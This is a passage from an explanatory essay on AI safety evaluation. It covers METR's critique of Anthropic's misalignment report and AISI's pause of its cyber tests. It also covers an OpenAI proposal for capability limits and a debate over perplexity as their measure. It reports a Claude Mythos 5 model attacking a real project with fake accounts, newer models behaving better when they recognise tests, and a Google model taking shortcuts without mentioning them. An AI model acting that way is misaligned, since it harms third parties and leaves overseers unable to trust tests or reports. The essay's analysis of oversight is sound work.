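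Smaller failures would be much more informative. If a flawed method made half of all weak models misbehave in minor ways and a sound method never did, ten well-behaved weak models in a row would be about 1,000 times as likely under the sound method. But this inference works only if developers would notice the misbehaviour, and Anthropic's models have misbehaved in minor ways anyway.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A low risk estimate is not evidence of low risk if the methods would produce it either way. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

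An AI model can also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. When AISI put newer Claude models in the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real project, the newer models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but if awareness explains it, the models might behave worse when they think the situation is real.

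### Conditions for going further

One way to deal with these problems is to require evidence of safety before each new step. AISI did this on a small scale after the Mythos 5 incident. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet access controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. Live monitoring helps catch failures that would otherwise go unseen, and restricting internet access limits the damage from those that monitoring misses.

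On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal goes much further than OpenAI's two-week pause in training, which was a response to a failure that had already happened.

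Their proposal mainly addresses the problem of applying lessons from weaker systems to stronger ones. If each step is small, what developers learned at the last level is more likely to apply at the next. The limits would also hold down the models' capabilities, and METR thinks limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low today. But once a company asks to pass a limit, the decision depends entirely on the evidence for its safeguards. If that evidence comes from tests that a model recognises as tests, the company could pass the limit without anyone knowing how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

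The limits also require a way to measure ability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct words in a passage of N words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave the correct words in a two-word passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on that passage, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

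Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity and offered to work with others on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could build a much more dangerous model without reaching the next limit. The step would look small when it was large, and the limits would lose their main advantage.

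Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. It is also how Google's model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, so a limit meant to make progress safer could leave developers with more failures they cannot see.
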